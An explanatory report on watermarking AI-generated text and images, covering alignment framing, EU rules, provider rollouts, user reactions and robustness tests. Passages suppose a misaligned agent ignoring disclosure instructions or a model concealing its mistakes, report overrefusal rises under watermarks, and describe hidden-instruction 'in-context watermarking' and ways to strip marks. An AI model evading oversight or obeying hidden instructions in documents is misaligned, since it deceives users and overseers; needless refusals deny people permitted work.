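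Aaronson defended that broad meaning of alignment under the name "reform" alignment. He described orthodox alignment researchers as worried mainly that a superintelligent AI will kill everyone, and a rival camp, AI ethics, as worried mainly about harms such as bias in current systems. He wanted one field that covered the whole range and started wherever it could measure progress. His slides, *Reform AI Alignment* (2023), therefore list watermarking alongside interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, and training on human feedback. *AI Safety and Theoretical Computer Science* (Aaronson, 2024) still presents watermarking as a contribution to AI safety, and gives cheating, deepfakes and fraud as the targets.

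To count as alignment work as well as safety work in this broad sense, watermarking needs some path from catching cheats to controlling a superhuman AI. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Aaronson what that path was. Aaronson answered that if people can't even stop GPT from giving advice on bomb-making, they have little hope of aligning something much smarter. He compared this to P versus NP, the great open problem of his field, where researchers have solved many smaller problems that are probably necessary steps toward any answer, but don't know how much work remains.

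This is a reasonable argument for work on refusals. Aaronson's examples were bomb-making advice, racist or sexist remarks, and help with finding security holes, all of which concern what a model does. A developer who prevents these behaviors learns something about controlling models. Developers don't learn the same thing from watermarking, because it would work just as well on a model that nobody could control. Aaronson does not seem to have claimed otherwise. He joked in the same interview that people kept asking whether he had made an AI love humanity yet, when he could spend five or ten years on watermarking alone without fully solving it.

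The European Commission gives watermarking a more limited place in safety. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those that present "systemic risk", to assess and reduce that risk. Under paragraph 27 of the guidelines, marking may, where appropriate, be part of a broader set of measures to do this. The guidelines are not binding, and paragraph 27 doesn't name the risks that marking would reduce, but other paragraphs suggest they are the risks that AI-generated content creates for elections and public debate. The largest online platforms have a separate legal duty to assess those risks, and the Commission expects marks to help them find such content. This is the claim about misuse on a larger scale, and it doesn't depend on marking improving a model's behavior.

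Some critics accept that watermarking is a safety measure but dispute its benefit. An article in Lawfare discusses watermarks as one of several proposed safety mechanisms for language models, but expresses doubt that they will do much good. It advises legislators against hard-to-reverse choices about such mechanisms.

So watermarking is a safety measure if safety includes preventing misuse. Whether it also helps with alignment depends on how it is used, and three uses come closest to helping.

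### Recognising text from an autonomous agent

An AI agent carries out tasks with little supervision, such as making bookings, answering letters or negotiating a purchase. Suppose an agent starts sending messages its user never wanted. The recipients may not know that a machine wrote the messages, and the user may not know they were sent.

Watermarking has an advantage here because the sampler adds the mark whether or not the agent cooperates, so investigators could check for it without relying on the agent's honesty. The EU's rules rely mainly on disclosure. Under paragraph 31 of the European Commission's guidelines, providers must design agents to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. A provider that can't predict whether an agent will deal with people should build it to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. But a disclosure that the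 model itself has to make will fail if the model ignores its instructions, which a misaligned model is most likely to do.

However, the mark can't distinguish an agent from a person using a chatbot. If a lawyer asks Claude to draft an e-mail and then sends it herself, the e-mail carries the same watermark as one that an agent wrote and sent unprompted. The mark also doesn't identify the person behind the agent. iClarified's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's AI Text, Here's How It Works* (2026) reports that Claude's watermark contains nothing that could be traced to a user, an organisation or a chat. The Commission asks for this restraint in paragraph 94, since the marking duty concerns how content was made and not who made it. An investigator would need the provider's records to find the person responsible.

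Much of what agents do, such as making payments, clicking and running commands, also leaves little or no watermarked text. Many of their messages are too short to test individually. An agent could evade detection by having an unwatermarked model rewrite its messages, as a human offender would.

How much watermarking helps with alignment depends on whether AI systems become able to deceive gradually or suddenly. Aaronson argued in 2023 that the ability would grow gradually, so that people would see clumsy attempts long before skilful ones. If he was right, watermarks could help expose early cases in which an agent doesn't remove them. They would be much less useful against a system that suddenly became competent at deception, though Aaronson thought people would have little hope in that case anyway.

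Even in the favourable case, the watermark only supplies evidence. Someone still has to notice the messages, test them, work out which agent sent them and shut it down. Logs of the agent's actions would usually help more, because they record what it did as well as what it wrote. The watermark is most useful to outsiders who have the text but not the logs.

### Keeping model output out of training data

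Developers train language models on web text, and models now write a growing share of it. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi, 2025) describes a worry that each generation of models will learn from the last, lose diversity and converge on the most typical ways of writing, though it adds that this may happen slowly. Developers could use watermark detectors to filter model-written text out of their training data.

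Filtering training data can tolerate more false positives than most uses of a watermark, because a developer who wrongly drops a web page loses only one page out of billions. The developer can therefore set a threshold low enough to catch many marked passages of only 50 words. At that threshold, the green-list detector would also discard just under 2% of human-written documents. That is a small loss for a training set, but the same error rate would be intolerable in a school, where a false positive can lead a teacher to wrongly accuse a student.

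The main difficulty is detecting all the AI text in a training set. A developer can use its own key to screen out its own models' text, but to screen out text watermarked by other developers, it needs their keys or access to their detectors. iClarified reports that Anthropic plans to offer a detection service, which would help if developers could afford to run it over a whole training set. Screening would still miss output from unmarked open-weight models and everything Claude wrote before Anthropic turned the watermark on.

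Such a filter has doubtful value for alignment. It could help if a model had picked up a bad habit, such as agreeing with whatever the user says, that its successors were likely to learn from its published answers. But the watermark shows only that the model wrote a text, and good answers carry it too. Developers often train on model-written text deliberately, because human-written examples cost more. To keep a bad habit out of the next model, a developer would have to look for the habit itself, and the watermark could at most narrow the search.

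### Showing that one model was trained on another's output

A watermark can leave a trace in any model that trains on the marked text. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) call this property radioactivity, borrowing a term from earlier work on images altered to leave a trace in any classifier trained on them. In their scenario, Alice runs a watermarked model and wants to prove that Bob trained his own model on data that included some of her model's answers.

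She could run her ordinary detector on text from Bob's model, but this rarely works. In the scheme that Sander and colleagues tested, the two preceding tokens determine the green list, and the lists for different pairs are unrelated. Bob's model can only have learned to prefer green words after pairs that appeared in the marked text it trained on. Most pairs in a typical passage weren't in that text, so the trace is usually too weak to distinguish from chance.

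If Bob has published his model's weights, Alice has a stronger test:

1. She takes marked text from her own model, of the kind she suspects Bob used.
2. She feeds it through Bob's model and records, at each position, which token his model predicts next.
3. She counts how many of the predictions are on the green list for that position.
4. She counts each combination of tokens only once, and skips any position whose preceding pair already appeared earlier in the text, because Bob's model could simply be copying the pattern in front of it.
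5. She calculates how likely such a high count would be if Bob's model had never trained on her model's output.

She also needs far more text than an ordinary detector does. If, for example, 25.5% of the predictions were green, where chance would give 25%, the z-score over 1,000 tokens would be less than 0.4, too low to distinguish from chance. Over about 136,000 tokens it would be 4.3, which chance alone would reach only once in 100,000 tests. Sander and colleagues scored up to millions of tokens.

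In their main experiment, a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters wrote 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens in all. The team used a strong green-list watermark, with γ at 0.25 and δ at 3, which multiplies a green word's odds by about 20. They then trained another 7-billion-parameter Llama model on mixtures in which the marked share ranged from 0% to 100%. With open weights, the test gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵ when only 5% of the training text was marked. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least that extreme if Bob's model had not trained on Alice's output.)

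Alice's test is stronger if she knows what Bob took. With 5% of his training text marked, the typical p-value was about one in 600,000 when he had used only 0.1% of the output she had kept as possible evidence, although results varied widely between runs. It fell below 10⁻³⁰ when he had used 10%. If Bob offers his model only as a service, she can still test the text it writes, but that test is much weaker. Bob would see little sign of the watermark in his model's performance, since its average score on four standard tests was 15.8 with no marked training text and 15.7 when all of it was marked.

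The trace may be weaker in practice. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that models deliberately trained to reproduce a watermark lost the ability after further training on ordinary text, and that they needed many more examples to learn watermarks that distort the text less. Bob might therefore be able to weaken the evidence with some extra training. The unbiased watermark in Gemini also distorts text far less than the one Sander and colleagues used, so it may leave a weaker trace. But their test can detect traces too faint to show in ordinary output, so it could still flag a model that no longer writes marked text.

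People mostly give commercial reasons for wanting such a test. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) repeats the result under the heading "Monitoring AI Models", as a way for companies to enforce their licences and prevent theft. *Position* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues that watermarks for protecting models naturally suit the interests of the models' developers, whereas other kinds have struggled because providers, platforms and users want different things. Companies do want this protection. In February 2026, Anthropic accused competitors of training their models on Claude's output, according to The Independent's *Anthropic accuses other companies of ‘distilling’ its Claude AI* (2026).

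Watermarking might also have a safety use. If researchers found that a popular model had learned to conceal its mistakes, they could use a radioactivity test to identify other models that had trained on its answers and might have learned the same behavior. They would still have to check each one, since a model can pick up another's vocabulary without the fault, and someone would then have to correct any faults they found. As with agents and training data, the alignment work would begin only after the watermark had provided a lead.

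### A side effect on refusals and truthfulness

Watermarking may also unintentionally affect alignment. Verma and colleagues tested whether it changes how often a model tells the truth, refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. Developers train these behaviors into a model by adjusting its word probabilities, and watermarking changes how words are chosen after that training.

Their main experiments used Phi-3-Mini, Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They ran each model without a watermark, with the green-list method, and with Aaronson's. For truthfulness, they used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and had GPT-4o-mini grade the answers from 0 to 5. For safety, they used 3,819 harmful prompts and had an AI judge class each response as safe or unsafe. They also used 680 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as "How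 to kill a Python process", to measure overrefusal, the refusal of reasonable requests.

All four models became less truthful under both watermarks, and the green-list method did more damage. The effects on refusals differed from model to model. Two of the models moved in opposite directions:

| Model and watermark | Refusals of harmless prompts | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, green-list | up 14.2% | fewer |
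| Phi-3-Mini, Aaronson's | up 43.5% | fewer |
| Qwen2-7B, green-list | down 7.0% | up 1.2% |
| Qwen2-7B, Aaronson's | down 9.1% | up 3.9% |

Phi-3-Mini looks safer in the last column only because it refused more requests of all kinds. The Llama and Mistral models gave more unsafe responses, while their overrefusals barely changed. In one example, the Llama model without a watermark refused to explain how to get away with insider trading. With the green-list watermark, it treated the request as a thought experiment and began listing steps. Such examples are only illustrations, because a model that picks its words at random can answer the same prompt differently between runs even without a watermark.

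Among the larger models, Mistral-Small-24B and Gemma-27B gave more unsafe responses under both watermarks, while Qwen2.5-14B became overcautious under the green-list method. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the safety of larger models was less sensitive to the green-list watermark but more sensitive to Aaronson's.

Verma and colleagues explain the green-list effect by noting that the lists ignore meaning. A word that usually begins a refusal may land on the red list while a word that begins a harmful answer lands on the green one. The reverse happens just as often, but the two effects don't quite cancel out, and on average the watermark tends to make the model's unlikely choices more likely. Suppose that a model starts a refusal with a probability of 90% and a harmful answer with a probability of 10%. With γ at 0.25 and δ at 2, the chance of refusal rises to 98.5% when only the refusal word is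 green, and falls to 55% when only the other word is. Averaged over all the possible lists, it drops from 90% to 85%, so the harmful answer becomes one and a half times as likely.

This can't be the whole explanation. If it were, a model that usually behaves well would get slightly worse at everything, giving more harmful answers and more needless refusals. But Phi-3-Mini and Qwen2-7B each got worse in one respect and better in the other.

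### Choosing the best of several answers

As a remedy, Verma and colleagues propose what they call Alignment Resampling. The provider generates two to four watermarked answers to each prompt, scores them with a reward model, which is a separate model trained to predict human preferences, and sends the user the best one. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, choosing the best of n answers raises the expected score by at least

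σ√(ln n) / √(π ln 2)

This is 0.56 standard deviations for two answers and 0.80 for four. Most of the gain comes from the first extra answer, and a provider who wanted a much larger gain would have to generate very many answers.

Picking the highest-reward answer from four per prompt made the watermarked models at least as truthful as the same models without a watermark, and they gave fewer unsafe responses. This selection hardly affected detection. With two answers per prompt, the detector for Aaronson's scheme missed 3.3% of the Llama model's marked texts, up from 2.5%, and the green-list detector's miss rate stayed at about 6%. Picking the most fluent answer instead did not help with the green-list method, which suggests that the watermark had damaged something other than the quality of the prose.

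The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of resampling, because the watermarked model gets four attempts and the unmarked model gets one. An unmarked model would also improve if a reward model chose the best of its four answers. Resampling can compensate for the watermark's harm, but it requires the provider to generate at least twice as much text.

It also creates a problem for Aaronson's scheme, which gives the same answer every time for a fixed prompt and key, so there is only one answer to choose from. Verma and colleagues solve this by adding a second random draw, but the scheme then no longer preserves the model's probabilities. In their example with two possible words, a word with a probability of 90% comes up only about 82% of the time.

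### How this fits with claims that quality does not change

These results seem to contradict what the designers and users of watermarks have said. Kirchenbauer and colleagues described the green-list method's effect on text quality as negligible, and Aaronson told AXRP that his scheme caused "zero degradation" in output quality. Anthropic says its method has no practical impact on the quality or content of Claude's answers, and its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* adds that the watermark doesn't change their meaning.

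The conflict is easy to resolve for the green-list method, which changes the word probabilities and so can change behaviour. Aaronson's scheme preserves them, so the effect Verma and colleagues found with it is more surprising. They point out that it preserves the probabilities only on average over all possible keys. With one key in use, the watermark removes randomness from word choice and can lead to different answers.

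This may matter most for the first word of an answer. Many chat programs place the same few formatting tokens before every answer, so if the watermark computes its numbers from only the last few tokens, it uses the same numbers to choose the first word every time. Suppose the number is 0.5 for a word that begins a refusal and 0.9 for "Sure". Under Aaronson's rule, the model refuses only if it gave the refusal word a probability above 87%. It will therefore always comply with harmful prompts that it would normally refuse 60% to 80% of the time. Another key could make it always refuse them. The refusal rate averaged over all keys is unchanged, but users get the results of the one key that the provider chose.

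This would fit the large and opposite shifts in Phi-3-Mini and Qwen2-7B, though it would not obviously explain why all four models became less truthful. If it is part of the cause, providers could easily avoid it by leaving the first few words unmarked or by changing keys often. It is also a reason to be cautious about calling the marked choices "low-stakes", as Simons does in reporting on Claude. Most of them are, but the sampler uses only probabilities, which don't distinguish a choice between "overcast" and "grey" from a choice between refusing and complying.

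Google's large trial on live Gemini traffic doesn't settle the question, because it measured how users rated answers. Few ordinary users ask for help with malware or insider trading, so a small rise in harmful answers would hardly affect the average rating. The users who received those answers might well have rated them highly.

There are equally good reasons not to assume that Gemini or Claude has the problem. Verma and colleagues did not test SynthID-Text, on which both companies' watermarks are based. The models they tested had at most 27 billion parameters and are now well behind the best. They also ran their main tests at a temperature of 1.0, where the sampler uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most likely words more strongly, and the damage became appreciable only above 0.6. They give about 0.7 as a common setting, so the effect would probably be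 smaller in many deployed systems than in the main results.

Any provider could test whether its watermark changes how often its model refuses requests. It would run harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes through the model with the watermark on and off, under several keys, and publish the refusal rates. The watermarked version is the one that matters for safety testing, since it is the one people use.

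## Which providers mark their output and what held others back

The provider of a closed model controls the sampler, so it can watermark all the text its service generates, but for years most providers didn't. In October 2025, Liu and colleagues could name only one text watermark in commercial use, Google's SynthID-Text, which ran in Gemini's web and mobile apps. By December 2026, Anthropic was marking Claude's text worldwide, and OpenAI had announced a watermark for ChatGPT's text in the European Union. Both companies cited EU law as the reason.

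### Google and OpenAI before 2026

Google had put SynthID-Text into Gemini by 2024, and it made the method freely available that year. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* announced that Transformers, a popular free library for running language models, would include code to add and detect the watermark. Providers could then mark their text without inventing their own method.

Few people seem to have noticed that Gemini's text was watermarked. In August 2026 Simons still hoped that Gemini would adopt text watermarking, and TechRadar's *New models will mark AI-generated content from day one* suggested that EU rules could push Google to follow Anthropic's example.

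OpenAI also had a text watermark but held it back. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had debated using it for roughly two years and that the tool had been ready for about a year. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes one of the newspaper's sources as saying, "It's just a matter of pressing a button." OpenAI responded that the method was highly accurate and withstood local changes such as paraphrasing, but did less well when someone altered the whole text, for example with a translation system. The company was still considering the watermark while it looked into alternatives.

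Internal documents that the Journal saw suggest a commercial reason as well. Willison (2024), a software developer who blogs about language models, quotes the main figures. In April 2023 OpenAI commissioned a worldwide survey, which found four-to-one support for an AI detection tool. In OpenAI's survey of ChatGPT users the same month, 69% believed that cheating-detection technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it added watermarks and a rival didn't.

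The survey asked users how they would respond if OpenAI alone marked its text, a condition that summaries tend to omit. The Decoder (2024), for instance, reported that a text detector would put off nearly a third of users. The survey doesn't show how many would object if every chatbot marked its output. Users who said they would use the service less would also not necessarily stop using it. If 30% of users each cut their use by a tenth, total use would fall by 3%, assuming their use was average to begin with. If they cut it by half, total use would fall by 15%. People also threaten to leave services more often than they do leave, so the survey is better evidence of what OpenAI feared than of what would have happened.

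Willison concluded that watermarking was ineffective and a competitive disadvantage, since a determined cheat could choose among several good models that left no mark. The competitive disadvantage follows from the survey, but watermarking is ineffective only against people who know which services mark their output and care enough to switch. The British fact checks discussed earlier suggest that many people who post fakes don't bother to switch.

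### Image generators

Marks on images met less resistance. OpenAI attached signed metadata to pictures from DALL-E 3. By August 2026, it listed both C2PA metadata and a SynthID watermark for supported images from ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. The watermark serves as a backup when the metadata is lost. Google, which developed SynthID, was already using it on its own images.

These two companies were not typical. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, examined 50 widely used image generators, most of which they took from the top results of Google Search and Apple's App Store. They made at least two pictures with each, one of "a PhD student" and one an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then read the documentation and any available code, inspected the metadata and ran every watermark detector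 they could find. Nineteen services (38%) had some machine-readable mark, and the share depended heavily on where the service got its model:

| Type of service | Tested | With a machine-readable mark |
|---|---|---|
| Company running its own model | 10 | 8 |
| App using other companies' models through an API | 15 | 6 |
| Model or app hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| App that doesn't disclose whose model it uses | 15 | 3 |

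Most of these marks were metadata, which twelve services used. Only eight of the 50 services (16%) had a watermark in the sense used here, a signal in the pixels. The watermark appeared in only some test pictures from five of those services, and in every test picture from the other three (6% of all 50).

The true figure may be higher, because the team could test only for watermarks with a public detector. Meta, which was not in the sample, says it watermarks its images but has not released a way to check. The count also gives a little-known phone app the same weight as ChatGPT, so the share of AI images that were marked was probably well above the share of services that marked them. The team tested before the EU's marking duty applied, so the result is a baseline rather than a measure of compliance. OpenAI's later move to SynthID would by itself raise the number of services with a watermark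 from eight to nine.

The unweighted count matters more for misuse, though, because a person who wants a picture without a machine-readable mark needs only one suitable generator. The team found no such mark in 31 of the 50. Most of those could be found through a web search or downloaded as an app, so avoiding the mark took no technical skill.

The numbers drop from the first row to the second because many developers who built apps on Stability AI's and OpenAI's models hadn't switched marking on or added it. The two companies put marks on pictures from their own services, but the marks did not automatically carry over to other companies' apps.

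Nine of the 50 services could put a visible label on their pictures, and five of those nine let users remove it, either by ticking a box or by moving to a paid plan. Customers may mind a hidden watermark less, because it doesn't spoil a picture as a logo does. But a company that sells unlabelled pictures has a reason not to want them identified as AI-made.

### Claude's text watermark and the reaction to it

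Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would mark their text from launch. The watermark applies in the Claude apps, in Claude Code, in the API that other companies build on, and when customers reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A developer who builds on a supported model gets marked text without doing anything, which closes the gap that Rijsbosch and colleagues found among image apps.

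Anthropic marks text everywhere, although the EU's AI Act doesn't require marks on text for readers outside the EU. It does so because, in its words, "we don't yet have a durable way to scope it by region". It is still evaluating other approaches, so worldwide coverage may be temporary.

Some customers objected at once. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026) relays a Business Insider report that dozens of people had posted on X about cancelling. The reporters interviewed four of them. A Chinese summary of the same report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), gives more of their reasons. They disliked having a lasting mark in their work, and some worried that clients would find traces of AI in it. Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy, cancelled a plan that starts at $100 a month. He feared that his own writing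 could carry the mark after Claude had only translated it, checked its spelling or corrected its citations, and that the mark could cause trouble in universities and workplaces with strict rules on AI. He was moving his programming to Cursor and Grok.

His worry is sound for translation, where Claude chooses every word and the result carries the full watermark, but weaker for spelling, because a few corrections rarely give a detector enough text to find the watermark. Stan (2026) makes a related complaint in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, that the watermark can flag proofread text, which the Act exempts, while a publisher may run an article written entirely by AI without a label.

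Writers also resented having no choice. Rands in Repose's *No way to opt out* (2026), a blog post by a heavy user of Claude Code, accepts marks on code that its author never claimed to have written. But he considers his prose his own, even after he has asked Claude for a critique and perhaps pasted in a sentence of the reply. He calls the policy "aggressively writer-hostile". Other critics said that the watermark made Claude write worse. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that experts rejected that claim.

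A TechRadar headline included the prediction that Claude would start "hemorrhaging customers". Only days after the announcement, Anthropic told Business Insider that it had seen no rise in cancellations. But many monthly subscribers had not yet reached a renewal date, and the company had a reason to play down the reaction. Still, dozens of angry posts are very few for a service of Claude's size, and a far smaller share than the 30% in OpenAI's survey.

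### Older Claude models and the detector

The AI Act gave providers until December 2, 2026 to make systems already on the market comply, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*. Anthropic had done most of this by November, when its support page listed 18 models. For 14 of them, the page showed three kinds of marking: text watermarks in Anthropic's own products, text watermarks through its cloud partners, and signed metadata on files. The 14 include Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, all older than the rule. For the other four (Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5), the page showed only one of the three.

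Text from Sonnet 4.6 also may not reliably carry the watermark when a developer changes the temperature or either of two other sampling settings from its default. A spammer who knew this could keep using Claude and avoid the watermark by editing one line of code.

The detector has been slower to arrive. In August Anthropic promised a detection service "soon", and the Chinese report described it as free for users and third parties. In November it was still in private preview. Applications were open to regulators, police, news organisations, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations, European civil society groups, and businesses that needed to check their own Claude output to meet their legal duties. On November 20, Stellman (2026) pointed out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that everyone else had to wait. A free public tool could check the signed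 metadata on files.

It makes sense to let police and fact-checkers check for the mark first, since they are the most likely to act on a finding. But a mark that only approved organisations can look for doesn't help a landlord with a suspicious reference letter or a reader who doubts a product review.

### OpenAI's European watermark and the remaining providers

OpenAI announced its own text watermark, textGrain, on October 5, 2026. It covers ChatGPT and Codex for eligible users in the EU, according to *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Developers using the API can opt in anywhere in the world. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations and opens the detector to researchers first.

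The limits on where the mark applies leave large gaps in coverage. Someone in another part of the world can use ChatGPT to write unmarked messages to victims in France. Anyone who wants thousands of comments or e-mails would naturally use the API, where marking is optional and spammers won't turn it on.

Detection is imperfect even when providers watermark their output. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages, with a false positive rate of around 1%. In 2023, the green-list method caught 98% of passages that long, with a far stricter threshold for flagging text. The tests used different texts and models, and newer models may leave less room for a watermark, so the figures don't show that OpenAI's method is worse.

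The rollout was due to start within weeks. A column by Timewell (2026), revised on November 6, still listed it as "EU-first, rolling out" and said that ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, were slower than others to mark text. Meta and the French company Mistral do not appear to have announced a text watermark by early December. In the 2025 tests, images from xAI and from Mistral's chatbot Le Chat carried metadata. Meta says it marks images with both metadata and a watermark.

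InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) reported in August that the major vendors had responded to the law with text watermarks and signed metadata. The claim about text was premature at best, since ChatGPT had no watermark until October at the earliest.

### Why no provider wanted to go first

Liu and colleagues argue that text watermarks stayed rare because the drawbacks fall on the provider that adds them while other people benefit. Teachers, voters and fraud victims gain if AI text is easier to recognise, but the provider gains little and may lose users who don't want their text identified. OpenAI's two surveys fit this argument well, since the general public strongly favoured detection and many of the people whose text would be detected did not.

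Some invented numbers make the problem clearer. Suppose two equally good chatbots have 100 million users each, and 10 million will leave a service that marks its text if the other one doesn't. Suppose also that marking brings its provider some small advantage, such as cleaner training data, worth as much as a million users. The provider's position, in millions of users, is then:

| | Rival marks | Rival doesn't mark |
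|---|---|---|
| Provider marks | 101 | 91 |
| Provider doesn't mark | 110 | 100 |

Each provider gains 9 million by not marking, whatever its rival does. Both therefore leave their text unmarked and end up with 100 million, although both would have 101 million if they marked together. A law that requires both to mark gets them to 101 million. But if a third service is just as good and escapes the law, each provider can lose to it the 10 million users who dislike marks, and both drop to 91 million.

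Competition is one of four barriers that Liu and colleagues describe. Another is deciding who can use the detector. If everyone can, attackers can probe it until they learn to remove or forge the mark, and if only some people can, somebody has to run the service and decide who deserves access. A third is that marks can be lost when text is rewritten. The last is that a mark doesn't show how much of the work a person did, which is unfair to people who put real effort into a text and use a model to polish it, especially non-native speakers. Villarroya raised nearly the same objection.

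Their remedy is to use watermarks where the person who bears the cost also wants the result. Filtering a developer's own output from its training data is one such use, and it needs no public detector. A company can have a model mark its summaries of confidential documents, so that it can trace a leak. They also favour what they call in-context watermarking, in which the mark comes from an instruction hidden in a document:

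1. A conference organiser hides an instruction in a paper before sending it out for review, for example to favour certain words.
2. A reviewer who should have read the paper gives it to a chatbot instead and asks for a review.
3. The chatbot follows the hidden instruction, so the review carries a pattern that the organiser can test for.

Hiding instructions in documents requires nothing from the provider and doesn't affect ordinary users, but it works only while models follow those instructions. Attackers use the same method to hijack AI agents, and developers are working hard to make models ignore it. It would also do little against fraud or propaganda, because no trusted party gives the offender a document first.

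### How well the incentive account fits 2026

The timing supports Liu and colleagues. OpenAI had a watermark it could have switched on in 2023, and any company could have used Google's code since 2024, yet Anthropic and OpenAI acted only when the law applied to both them and their competitors. OpenAI's decision about where to use its watermark supports them even more strongly. It marks ChatGPT's text by default in the one market where its rivals have the same duty, and it leaves the choice to API customers, who could easily switch providers.

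Google's choice is harder to explain, because no law required it to mark Gemini's text. Perhaps it lost no users because hardly any of them knew. It also has more to gain than most providers, because a company that runs large platforms keeps some of the benefit that normally goes to others. Rijsbosch and colleagues noticed that many of the companies that marked their images also ran a search engine or a social or digital media platform. Such companies may want to recognise AI content when it returns to their services, and EU law can hold large platforms responsible for the risks of what they distribute.

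Anthropic's worldwide watermark offers a way to test how many customers marking alone drives away. Outside the EU, a Claude user who dislikes the mark can switch to ChatGPT and get unmarked text by default, while in the EU both companies are meant to mark their output. If fear of marks makes people leave, Claude should lose more customers in the United States than in Germany, after allowing for other differences between the two markets. Anthropic's early statement about cancellations suggests that the effect is small, but a breakdown by region over several months would be much better evidence.

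Liu and colleagues also warned that regulation alone would not lead to wide adoption, which now looks partly wrong. Within about two months of the August deadline, one of the largest providers was marking text worldwide and another had committed to doing so in Europe. They were right that a law applies only within its own territory, as OpenAI's European watermark illustrates. They also expected that some users who object to marks would run open models on their own computers, where no provider controls the sampler.

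## How well a mark survives editing

Editing can remove a watermark before anyone checks for it. This can happen by accident, such as when a website compresses a picture, an editor tightens a paragraph, or a colleague translates a memo, or because someone wants the mark gone. Designers can prepare for accidental removal by testing the mark against common edits. Deliberate removal is harder to prepare for because the person can keep trying different changes until one works.

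*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar distinction. In the paper, a watermark is weak if it resists only a specified set of changes, and strong if nobody with realistic computing power can erase it without significantly damaging the content. Current watermarks can meet the weak standard fairly well, at least in long passages. The paper proves that, under two assumptions, strong watermarks can't exist.

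### Why edits weaken a text watermark

In Aaronson's scheme and SynthID-Text, the number attached to each word depends on that word and the few before it. If an editor changes one word, the detector computes the wrong numbers for that word and the next three or four. Those numbers look random, but the evidence in the rest of the text is unaffected.

Suppose a scheme assigns each word a number based on the three words before it, and someone deletes 15% of the words at random. A remaining word keeps its number only if all three words before it survive, which happens 0.85³, or 61%, of the time. The text is also 15% shorter, so the z-score falls to 0.61 × √0.85, or about 57% of its original value. A text that started at 6 would end at 3.4, still above the 2.3 needed for a 1% false positive rate. If half the words are deleted, only one remaining word in eight keeps its number, and the z-score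 drops from 6 to about 0.5.

A scheme that uses only one preceding word as context loses less of its mark to each edit. But the same contexts recur more often, which makes a model's answers more alike.

### Light edits and mixed documents

Measurements of light editing agree with this arithmetic. *ByteMark* (2026) tested texts by three open models after deleting 15% of the words or inserting 15% extra random tokens. In random pairs of one edited SynthID-marked text and one human text, the marked text scored higher more than 99.8% of the time. This figure measures how well the scores separate, and a detector could still miss many edited texts if it kept a threshold chosen for unedited ones. Anthropic similarly says that light editing "probably won't remove" Claude's watermark completely.

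A mark can also become undetectable when someone pastes an unedited marked answer into a longer report. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) placed 400-token marked answers from Qwen3.5-27B inside unmarked Wikipedia text. At a false positive rate of 1%, a detector that scored the whole document missed the mark once the document passed about 4,000 tokens. For a given marked answer, the z-score is inversely proportional to the square root of the document's length, so an answer with a z-score of 7.4 alone would have 2.3 in a document ten times as long.

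The team at Meta also built a detector that searches for marked stretches and corrects statistically for looking in many places. It easily found 400 marked tokens in a 12,000-token document, where they made up only 3.3% of the text. In an 8,000-token document, it still succeeded when the 400 tokens were split into three pieces, but it struggled with five pieces of about 80 tokens each. A better detector can therefore recover much of the detection ability lost when marked text is mixed into a longer document.

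### Translation and paraphrase

The most thorough recent evaluation is in *AutoMark* (Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev, 2026), from ETH Zurich. Two open-weight models wrote replies of 200 to 300 tokens to 1,000 English and 1,000 Chinese prompts, and each detector's false positive rate was set at 1%. The replies were then changed in four ways. Two were crude stress tests, one deleting half the words and the other replacing half with random synonyms. In the other two, a second language model paraphrased the reply or translated it into another language and back. The table gives the percentage of English replies that each detector caught, using the worst result from five keys.

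| Model and watermark | Unedited | Half deleted | Half synonyms | Translated and back | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Aaronson's | 93 | 7 | 8 | 66 | 57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SynthID-Text | 95 | 12 | 10 | 84 | 71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ConcordMark | 96 | 34 | 48 | 89 | 82 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, Aaronson's | 95 | 4 | 5 | 50 | 61 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, SynthID-Text | 97 | 6 | 7 | 60 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, ConcordMark | 98 | 20 | 25 | 81 | 83 |

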